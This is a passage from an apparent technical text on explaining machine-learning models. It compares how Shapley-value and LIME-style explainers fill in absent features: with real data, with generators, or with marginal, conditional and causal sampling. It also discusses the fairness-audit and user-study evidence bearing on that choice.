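Similar rows soon run out as the number of known features grows, and a normal distribution can't describe data such as images. Frye and colleagues therefore trained a generative neural network to draw the absent features given any set of known ones. Their other method trains a network to predict the black-box model's output from incomplete rows, without generating the absent features. If the training minimises the squared error, the best possible prediction is the conditional average $v(S)$. This method needs the black-box model's predictions only for observed rows, so it is a real-data explainer, though it depends on a second trained network.

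Frye and colleagues used the generative method to compare two neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They made the second network by training the first one further, with a penalty for depending on sex. The two gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. When the absent features came from their marginal distribution, the importance of sex fell to zero for the second network. With the generative method, the two networks received similar explanations. This shows that it is harder to manipulate the method's explanations by changing how a model behaves on inputs unlike the data. It doesn't show how accurate the generator was, because the correct importance values are unknown.

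The researchers also ran a test with a known answer. In 99% of 10,000 artificial cases, all twenty features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A detector identified every outlier, and a correct explanation should give the first five features the largest shares. With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed when there was little noise, and two thirds failed when there was more. Marginal sampling pastes values from one case into another, which often mixes values near 0 with values near 1 and so creates new outliers. Conditional sampling failed much less often, but in this test it drew the absent features from the distribution the researchers had designed, not from a generator that could make mistakes.

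### Neighbours for a local surrogate

LIME needs complete inputs similar to the case being explained, rather than replacements for absent features. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) kept LIME's basic approach but replaced its sampling with generators for different kinds of data.

For tabular data, the program picks a random real row within a chosen distance of the case being explained and adds a little normally distributed noise. If there are many features, it first describes each row by the few directions in which the data vary most, adds the noise there, and converts the result back. For images, it uses a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another turns the list back into an image. The program changes the numbers slightly to produce a similar image. For text, it replaces one word with another that occurs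 in similar contexts. It generates these artificial inputs in batches and stops when the explanation and its error no longer change much.

The clearest comparison with LIME uses points along a spiral in a plane. A neural network was trained to predict the length of the spiral up to each point, and it explained 99.9% of the variance in new data. At the point (0, 8), the spiral runs almost horizontally. Moving one unit left along it adds about one unit of length, so the horizontal coordinate should matter most. LIME gave high importance to the vertical coordinate because many of its samples landed between the arms of the spiral, where the network had no training data. MeLIME gave the horizontal coordinate the most importance and the right sign.

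In a test on measurements of 150 iris flowers, both methods gave reasonable explanations of why a random forest assigned one flower to its species. LIME's surrogate differed from the forest's prediction by about 0.12, and MeLIME's by at most 0.04. Botari and colleagues take this as a reason to trust MeLIME more. However, they explained only one flower, and a linear surrogate fits a small neighbourhood more easily than a large one, so the smaller error doesn't show that realistic inputs helped.

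Their film-review example shows that replacing words with similar ones doesn't always produce realistic text. One generated sentence praised "elegant technology for wonderful masses", which a reviewer would be unlikely to write. The classifier gave it a 0.820 probability of being positive, compared with 0.710 for the original. The unrealistic wording does little harm here because the classifier uses only word frequencies, but a model that takes word order into account might respond unpredictably.

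### Portraits with different hair

Images were an early use for generators, because greyed-out patches are obviously unrealistic. In 2020, Agarwal and Nguyen used generative models to fill in the removed parts of an image with plausible content, a technique called inpainting. But an explainer that removes patches at random rarely removes a large object completely. Suppose a person's hair covers ten patches and the explainer replaces each with probability 0.75. It replaces all ten in only about 6% of the images. In the others, some of the original hair remains, and a good inpainting model tends to match its colour.

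*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) instead changes the whole image at once, using one of two generators. The first is a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers and can convert it back exactly. The method moves this list part of the way towards a random one and converts the result into a new portrait. The second is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. Here the method converts the original into noise in a way that the model can reverse, then adds some randomness during the reversal.

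LIME's marks for kept and removed patches no longer work when every patch changes. POMELO replaces them with a similarity score for each patch:

$$r_i=1-\frac{\text{distance between the original and new pixels}}{\text{largest possible distance}}$$

An unchanged patch has a score of 1. The linear surrogate then predicts the model's output from these scores, so its coefficients show which patches affect the prediction when they change.

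Ademi and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognised hair colour in small portraits of celebrities with 91% accuracy. To check whether the generated portraits resembled real ones, they measured the distance between a neural network's internal representations of the generated portraits and those of the training images. A smaller distance means a more typical image.

| Images | Score |
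|---|---|
| Generated by the flow | 398 |
| Real portraits held back from training | 413 |
| Generated by the diffusion model | 415 |
| Patches filled by inpainting | 418 |
| Patches replaced with their average colour | 423 |
| Patches blurred | 496 |
| Patches greyed out | 611 |
| Photographs of unrelated objects and animals | 640 |
| Patches blacked out | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a portrait with black patches resembles a portrait less than a photograph of something else does. Replacing patches with their average colour scored almost as well as using the generators and took far less computation, but it didn't strike a good balance between staying close to the original and producing varied images.

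Explanations from the generated portraits, especially those from the flow, overlapped more than LIME's with hair outlines drawn by people. The overlap shows that the explanations match what people expect, but the network might have used something other than hair. The deletion and insertion tests again tended to favour methods that altered pixels in the same way as the test, so Ademi and colleagues hesitate to draw conclusions from them. They also acknowledge that if every blond person in the data had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eye colour together and the explanation would highlight both.

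### More queries and another model to trust

Generators can supply as many inputs as an explainer needs. POMELO used 800 for each explanation, whereas SLISE had only 32 cars. Generating more inputs mainly takes more computing time. LIME's usual methods produced 1,000 portraits in about 2 seconds, the flow in 5 and the diffusion model in 35. More queries provide more information about the model but none about the data. A generator trained on 32 cars can draw only on those cars and its built-in assumptions.

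This matters most in regions with little data. In the population described earlier, about 44% of the people had combinations of attributes that were missing from the sample. A real-data explainer can't query the model about these people, but a generator might produce some of them. It might also produce impossible people, and it has the least data to learn from in the same regions where the black-box model had little training data. A user can see that a Cohort Shapley average over three people is unreliable, but an average over 1,000 generated people looks precise even if the generator learned from the same three.

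Users of SLISE or Cohort Shapley have to trust the data table and the tolerance or similarity rule they choose. They can look up every row behind an explanation. Users of a generator also have to trust its assumptions, its training and the size of the neighbourhood it samples. Ademi and colleagues note that they need the black-box model's training data, or similar data, to train their generator.

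The main objection is that the generator is a second model whose errors enter the explanation. Björklund and colleagues raised a similar objection about generating jets. Even a generator that never produces an impossible row can distort an explanation by producing rows in the wrong proportions. In the two-feature income model, the prediction for a 68-year-old is 26 if retired and 44 if not. If 90% of people that age are retired, the average prediction for that age is 27.8. A generator that makes only half of them retired gives an average of 35.

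Small departures from the data can also affect predictions, depending on the model. The models $f=x_1$ and $g=11x_1-10x_2$ agree when the two features are equal. If a generator gets $x_2$ wrong by 0.1, $f$'s prediction stays the same but $g$'s changes by 1. A generator that works well for one model can therefore be unsuitable for another trained on the same data.

The usual reply is that anyone can compare generated inputs with real ones the generator hasn't seen. Mase and colleagues' test for realistic rows, which most of the independently sampled housing rows failed, would work for any generator. But one score can't show that a generator is good enough. The score for the portraits measures how typical they are, so a generator that produced only typical faces would score well. The flow's portraits scored as more typical than real ones, which might mean that the flow leaves out unusual faces.

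A more relevant check is to compare the black-box model's predictions for generated and real inputs, because errors in the generated inputs affect the explanation only if they change the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues did this for the housing regression. Shuffling ZN freely produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and their restricted shuffle removed most of it. In Frye and colleagues' outlier test, the detector's outputs for conditionally sampled cases matched its outputs for real ones, but its outputs for marginally sampled cases were very different.

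Shapley methods need the right average prediction for each set of known features, and a generator can match the overall distribution of predictions without getting these averages right. Aas and colleagues mention that the conditional average predicts the model's output with the smallest expected squared error, a property that could be used to test generators. A tester could hide some features of held-out rows, calculate $v(S)$ with several generators, and see which has the smallest average squared error against the model's predictions for the complete rows. This would rank the generators without a known correct explanation, but it wouldn't show how accurate the best one is, because even a perfect generator can't predict the effect of the hidden features exactly. A large error could also go unnoticed where there are few held-out rows.

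## Whether an explanation should follow the model or the data

One objection to explainers that preserve correlations is that, even with a perfect generator, they can give credit to a feature the model ignores, because that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

### Credit for a thermometer the program ignores

Suppose a cold store has two thermometers, and a program calculates an alarm score from the first one alone, so $f=x_1$. Each reading follows a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. When both readings are 1, the score is 1 and its average is 0. A Shapley explanation divides that difference between the two thermometers. The table shows the value function with marginal and with conditional sampling.

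| Known readings | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where the explainer knows the second reading but not the first. Marginal sampling then draws the first reading from all days, so the average score is 0. Conditional sampling draws it from days when the second reading was also 1, and on those days the first reading averages 0.9. The second thermometer's share is therefore

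$$\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45$$

with marginal and conditional sampling respectively, which leaves 1 or 0.55 for the first. Disconnecting the second thermometer would not change the score, yet the conditional explanation gives it almost half the credit.

An explanation can use only real cases and still avoid this result. Among days with the same first reading, the second has a standard deviation of 0.44, but the score stays the same. A linear surrogate fitted to the real days by least squares has a coefficient of exactly 1 for the first reading and 0 for the second. The data therefore contain evidence that the program ignores the second thermometer. Conditional Shapley values don't show this because they measure how much each reading helps someone guess the score, and the second reading helps a lot if the first is unknown.

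### Two readings that never differ

If the correlation reaches 1, that evidence disappears. The table compares three programs, which use the first reading, the second reading, and the average of the two, respectively.

| Readings | Can they occur? | Uses the first | Uses the second | Uses the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

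A method that uses only real cases and their predictions receives the same data from all three programs, so it must return the same explanation for each (or the same distribution of explanations, if it makes random choices). An explanation that names the first thermometer is right for only one of the programs. Conditional Shapley values are 0.5 for each thermometer, which happens to be right for the program that uses the average. More days of readings would not distinguish the programs, but a single query at (1, 0) would.

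The limit applies to SLISE, Cohort Shapley and any other method that uses only the same information. TreeSHAP can sometimes avoid it because it also uses the structure of the trees, including which features they split on.

When two readings are almost equal, real cases give some evidence of how the program responds to differences between them. Unless the program is known to be linear, though, that evidence covers only the differences that occur. At a correlation of 0.99, the readings typically differ by about 0.14, and no number of such days can show what the program would do if they differed by 3.

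### Changing an input as an intervention

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal sampling by distinguishing the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. The two thermometers agree because the same air surrounds them, but the program's inputs are just two numbers, and anyone can change one without the other. These inputs cause the output, and we need no other causal knowledge to work out the effect of setting some of them.

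In the theory of causation, observing that a quantity has some value differs from setting it to that value. Observing a high second reading is evidence of a high first reading. Typing a high number into the second field is not. Judea Pearl's notation marks the second kind of change with "do", and for a program's inputs it gives

$$E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the value function with marginal sampling, which preserves the correlations among the absent features and breaks only their correlations with the features the explainer has set.

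Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with two binary features that are always equal and a model that uses only the first. When both features are 1, the prediction is ½ above average. Conditional sampling gives each feature ¼, while marginal sampling gives the second feature nothing. The theorem behind Shapley values guarantees that a contributor who never adds anything receives nothing. They explain that this guarantee applies to the value function, not the model. The second feature's ¼ is consistent with it because, with conditional sampling, the value function changes when that feature becomes known, even though the model never uses it.

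On this view, SHAP's approximation computes the right quantity, and its original definition was a mistake. If so, the researchers who built better conditional samplers were improving estimates of the wrong quantity, and the low errors that Aas and colleagues reported for their methods were measured against it.

The argument is convincing if we want to know what the program does with its inputs. But it doesn't show that this is always what we want to know, and it doesn't make the program's outputs at unusual inputs any more meaningful. The models $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ received very different shares earlier. Each model's shares describe its function correctly, but no real case supports the difference between them.

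Mase and colleagues add an objection from earlier work by Owen and Prieur. Suppose two binary features can be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), but never (1, 1). For a case at (0, 1), changing only the first feature gives (1, 1), which is impossible. They argue that such a change is meaningless and so can't contribute to that feature's importance. Janzing and colleagues would presumably answer that the model still returns a number at (1, 1). The two sides disagree about whether an explanation should account for that number.

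### Faults of both choices

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that conditional sampling can wrongly give a feature the model ignores as much credit as the one it uses. In one example, the model is $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. Nearly all cases have $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, but a very rare case has $x=5$ and $y=5$. Its prediction is 25, about 22.5 above average. No other case has either value, so $x$ or $y$ alone identifies the case, and each feature gets half the difference, about 11.25.

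The same thing happens whenever every value of a case is unique in the table, as is often true of continuous features. Fixing the first feature in each order then leaves only that case's row, so that feature gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional sampling gave credit to the other seven too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten shares identical. For a patient whose prediction is 40 above average, each feature would receive 4, whatever its coefficient.

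They tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other as equal, a version of Cohort Shapley's similarity rule. This helped, but the two settings gave different explanations, and they found no clear way to decide how much smoothing to use.

Marginal sampling, and the simpler method of taking absent features from one fixed case, have a different weakness when features are correlated. A training method that favours using few features may keep one of two nearly identical features and drop the other, largely by chance. The explanation then gives a large share to the one it kept and nothing to the other. Mase and colleagues point out that this makes it unpredictable which feature will seem important, whereas Cohort Shapley gives identical features equal shares if the user applies the same similarity rule to both. An engineer studying that particular model would want to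 know which feature it kept, but this would tell a doctor little about what matters for diabetes.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to averaging over a population, even when the features are independent. Let the model be $x_1+x_2$, where each feature is 1 or 2. If 90% of cases have $x_1=2$ and half have $x_2=2$, then for the case (2, 2), $x_1$ gets a share of 0.1 and $x_2$ gets 0.5, although the features have equal values and the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the prediction is unusual, and a value equal to its average explains none of the difference.

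Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both choices in general. They argue that Shapley values have mathematical properties people would not expect of an explanation and fit poorly with established accounts of what people want from explanations. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. According to Mase and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues describe the choice of sampling as a catch-22 because conditional methods require knowledge of how the features vary together, while interventional methods can depend on impossible combinations of feature values.

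Comparing methods can't resolve this, because there is no known correct answer to check them against. Mase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes, when ten different issues each lost her more than 10,000. She would have won if any one of those issues had been absent, so it is unclear which to blame. We may know exactly what would have happened without each issue and still disagree about how to divide the blame.

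### Unfairness without the protected feature

An auditor may need an explanation that gives credit to a feature the model does not use. Lenders in the United States once refused loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, many of whom were Black, a practice known as redlining. A model that uses a person's neighbourhood but not their race can have the same effect. Marginal sampling gives race no credit, however closely the predictions follow it, while conditional sampling gives it some because knowing a person's race helps to guess the model's prediction for them.

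For this reason, Mase and colleagues count Cohort Shapley's ability to credit features the model doesn't use as an advantage. These features need not have been in the training data. An auditor can add a column for race and include it in the analysis, as Mase and colleagues did in their study of COMPAS.

Sundararajan and Najmi use fairness to argue the opposite. Suppose a rule forbids a model from using a certain feature, and the model doesn't use it. A conditional explanation may still attribute a large share of the prediction to that feature, which would lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the developers had broken the rule. Both arguments are sound, but this one concerns a rule against using the feature, while the other concerns a rule against treating groups differently, even indirectly. An auditor can check the first rule by changing race in the input and seeing whether the prediction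 changes, but checking the second requires comparing the predictions that people in different groups actually receive.

Someone who wants advice needs an explanation that follows the model. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that telling a rejected loan applicant to change a feature the model doesn't use would be bad advice.

Conditional shares can also understate unfairness. Mase and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues with observing that including a feature closely related to a protected one can make the protected one look less important than it is. In the thermometer example, let $x_2$ be the protected feature and $x_1$ the related one that the model uses. If the analysis includes only $x_2$, its share is 0.9. Including $x_1$ halves this to 0.45. If $x_1$ appears in two identical columns, $x_2$ gets credit only when it is added first of the three, and its share falls to 0.3.

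A company could therefore make its model look fairer by recording the same information several times. Analysing the protected feature alone prevents this, but it attributes the whole difference between groups to that feature, including any part that other features might justify. An auditor has to decide which features may count as a justification, whichever sampling method is used.

### When unrealistic queries are justified

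Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the model or true to the data?* (2020) that the right kind of sampling depends on the application. An explanation that is true to the model shows how the model responds to its inputs, and one that is true to the data shows how the predictions relate to the features in the population. Fonseca and Stoyanovich adopt this distinction for ExplainerPFN and aim to be true to the data, which they consider the only coherent aim when nobody can query the model.

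An explanation that is true to the model still depends on data, because it compares a case with some population. Mase and colleagues give a table of four probabilities of catching measles, one officially estimated and three invented.

| | Not immune | Immune |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 0 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0.90 | 0.03 |

A person who is exposed and not immune has a predicted probability of 0.90. If everyone in the comparison population is neither exposed nor immune, marginal sampling attributes all 0.90 to exposure. If everyone in it is both exposed and immune, marginal sampling attributes 0.87 to the lack of immunity and nothing to exposure. The model is the same in both cases, and no query is unrealistic.

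The clearest reason for making unrealistic queries is that the model will soon be used in new conditions. If the first thermometer in the cold store fails and keeps showing 0 while the air warms up, the program will receive readings such as (0, 3), which are absent from the records. A program that uses only the first reading will not raise the alarm. Querying it at (0, 3) reveals this, whereas the conditional shares of 0.55 and 0.45 might lead an engineer to think the second thermometer provides some protection.

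A loan applicant who pays off one debt creates a similar situation. Their other figures stay the same, so the new combination may be unusual among past applicants, but it is real and the lender will have to assess it. If the model gives a strange prediction, the applicant needs to know. A poor prediction outside the training data does not distort the explanation here, because it is the prediction the applicant will get.

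The second justification is that someone wants to know what a function computes, regardless of which inputs it will receive. A developer may need to confirm that a prohibited column has no effect, or find out which of two bicycle-weather columns a network uses. Unrealistic inputs are good for showing that a feature is unused, because a model that ignores a feature does so on every input. They are less useful for showing that a feature matters, so Mase and colleagues call permutation importance a "one way diagnostic". If shuffling a feature hardly changes the accuracy, the feature probably has only a small role in the predictions, but a large drop may mean that the feature is important or that the model is extrapolating badly.

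Neither justification supports shuffling a whole column and reporting the average. The engineer cares about a failed sensor and the applicant about one repaid debt, and each can query the model on the relevant inputs. A random shuffle mixes a few such cases with many that never occur, such as the retired nine-year-old, and the average doesn't show which cases produced the result.

### Eight Shapley variants and 37 reviewers

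If the choice depends on the purpose, it matters how people use the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight versions of Shapley values that differ in where the values for absent features come from. The study used five datasets, on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud, with two kinds of model for each. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews.

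For each case, a participant saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest shares, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The program chose the variant at random and didn't show which it was. For comparison, some cases came without an explanation.

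The table gives odds ratios. A clarity value above 1 means that participants were more likely than average to call the explanation clear. The confidence and accuracy values are relative to cases with no explanation.

| Source of the absent features' values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| each feature drawn independently | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| absent features drawn together, as in marginal sampling | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
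| conditional sampling | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| average values | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| uniform random values | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| altered cases with a different prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants rated the variant with fully independent features as the clearest, although it breaks every correlation between features. Its odds ratio of 1.52 means that if participants called an average explanation clear half the time, they would call this one clear 60% of the time. Conditional sampling increased their confidence the most. No variant had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may lead people to trust a model more without making better decisions.

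They suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier for people to follow, but the figures support this only weakly. Ordinary marginal sampling is also true to the model, but it was rated slightly less clear than conditional sampling. The gap between conditional and fully independent sampling is only about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent, so it could be due to chance.

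The comparison may also have been unfair to conditional sampling, because participants saw explanations from neural networks that the researchers had trained to approximate each variant quickly. The network for fully independent features chose the same top feature as a slow reference calculation in 82% of cases, but the network for conditional sampling did so in only 63%, so its explanations were often poor approximations.

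The accuracy results are imprecise too. The 95% interval for conditional sampling runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, which is consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. More importantly for this dispute, nobody asked the participants which features the model used or whether it treated a group unfairly, and people can draw wrong conclusions from an explanation they find clear.

The study also compared the ratings with standard automatic tests, including deletion and insertion. Better test scores were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that attributed a prediction mostly to a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume such explanations are easier to understand.

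### Dividing credit along a causal graph

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out causal variants, which they considered too slow for their setting and too dependent on strong assumptions. These variants try to account for the connections between features without crediting features for mere correlation. They use a causal graph, in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first directly influences the second. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

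Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called DAG-SHAP in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. In their example, the model uses both $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which equals $X_1$ plus a part of its own. They object that marginal sampling misses the influence $X_1$ has through $X_2$, because it draws $X_2$ as if $X_1$ had not changed. They also object that when only $X_2$ is known, conditional sampling draws likely values of $X_1$ based on $X_2$ and gives $X_2$ credit for them, although $X_2$ has no influence on $X_1$.

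Earlier causal methods also have problems, according to Sun and colleagues. Some add each feature only after its causes, so $X_1$ always comes before $X_2$ and gets no credit for their interaction in the model. Others pass credit along the arrows but assume that only features with no incoming arrows contribute independently, which leaves out the part of $X_2$ that doesn't come from $X_1$.

DAG-SHAP treats the arrows in the causal graph, rather than the features, as the contributors in the Shapley formula. If $X_1$ has one arrow to the model's output and another to $X_2$, the method can switch each on separately. It averages over the orders of arrows that respect the graph. Sun and colleagues prove that DAG-SHAP is the only method that meets four conditions: credit follows causal effects, the shares add up to the difference from the average prediction, a feature gets credit for combinations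 with the features it influences, and each feature gets credit only for its own part. They also report that it outperforms existing methods on real and artificial datasets.

The method doesn't avoid unrealistic queries. Suppose $X_2$ is the sum of $X_1$ and a separate part, each between 0 and 1. If $X_1$ is 0.2, $X_2$ can't exceed 1.2. But if the arrow to the output already carries 0.2 while the arrow to $X_2$ still carries a background value of 0.9, the model can receive an $X_1$ of 0.2 with an $X_2$ as high as 1.9, a combination that could never occur.

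DAG-SHAP also assumes that the supplied graph is correct, and the shares can depend entirely on that graph. Suppose a credit model uses only income, which has a correlation of 0.9 with schooling, and both are one standard deviation above average. If schooling influences income, 0.9 of income's deviation from the average comes from schooling and the other 0.1 is income's own part. Crediting each feature for its own part then gives schooling a share of 0.9 and income a share of 0.1. If income influences schooling instead, income gets 1 and schooling gets nothing. When both features are normally distributed, their joint distribution is the same either way, so the direction has to come from an experiment or other knowledge.

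An arrow between the two thermometers would be wrong in either direction, because the air temperature influences both readings. Unless the table has a separate measurement of the air temperature, a graph of the recorded features can't include the cause of the correlation between the two readings.
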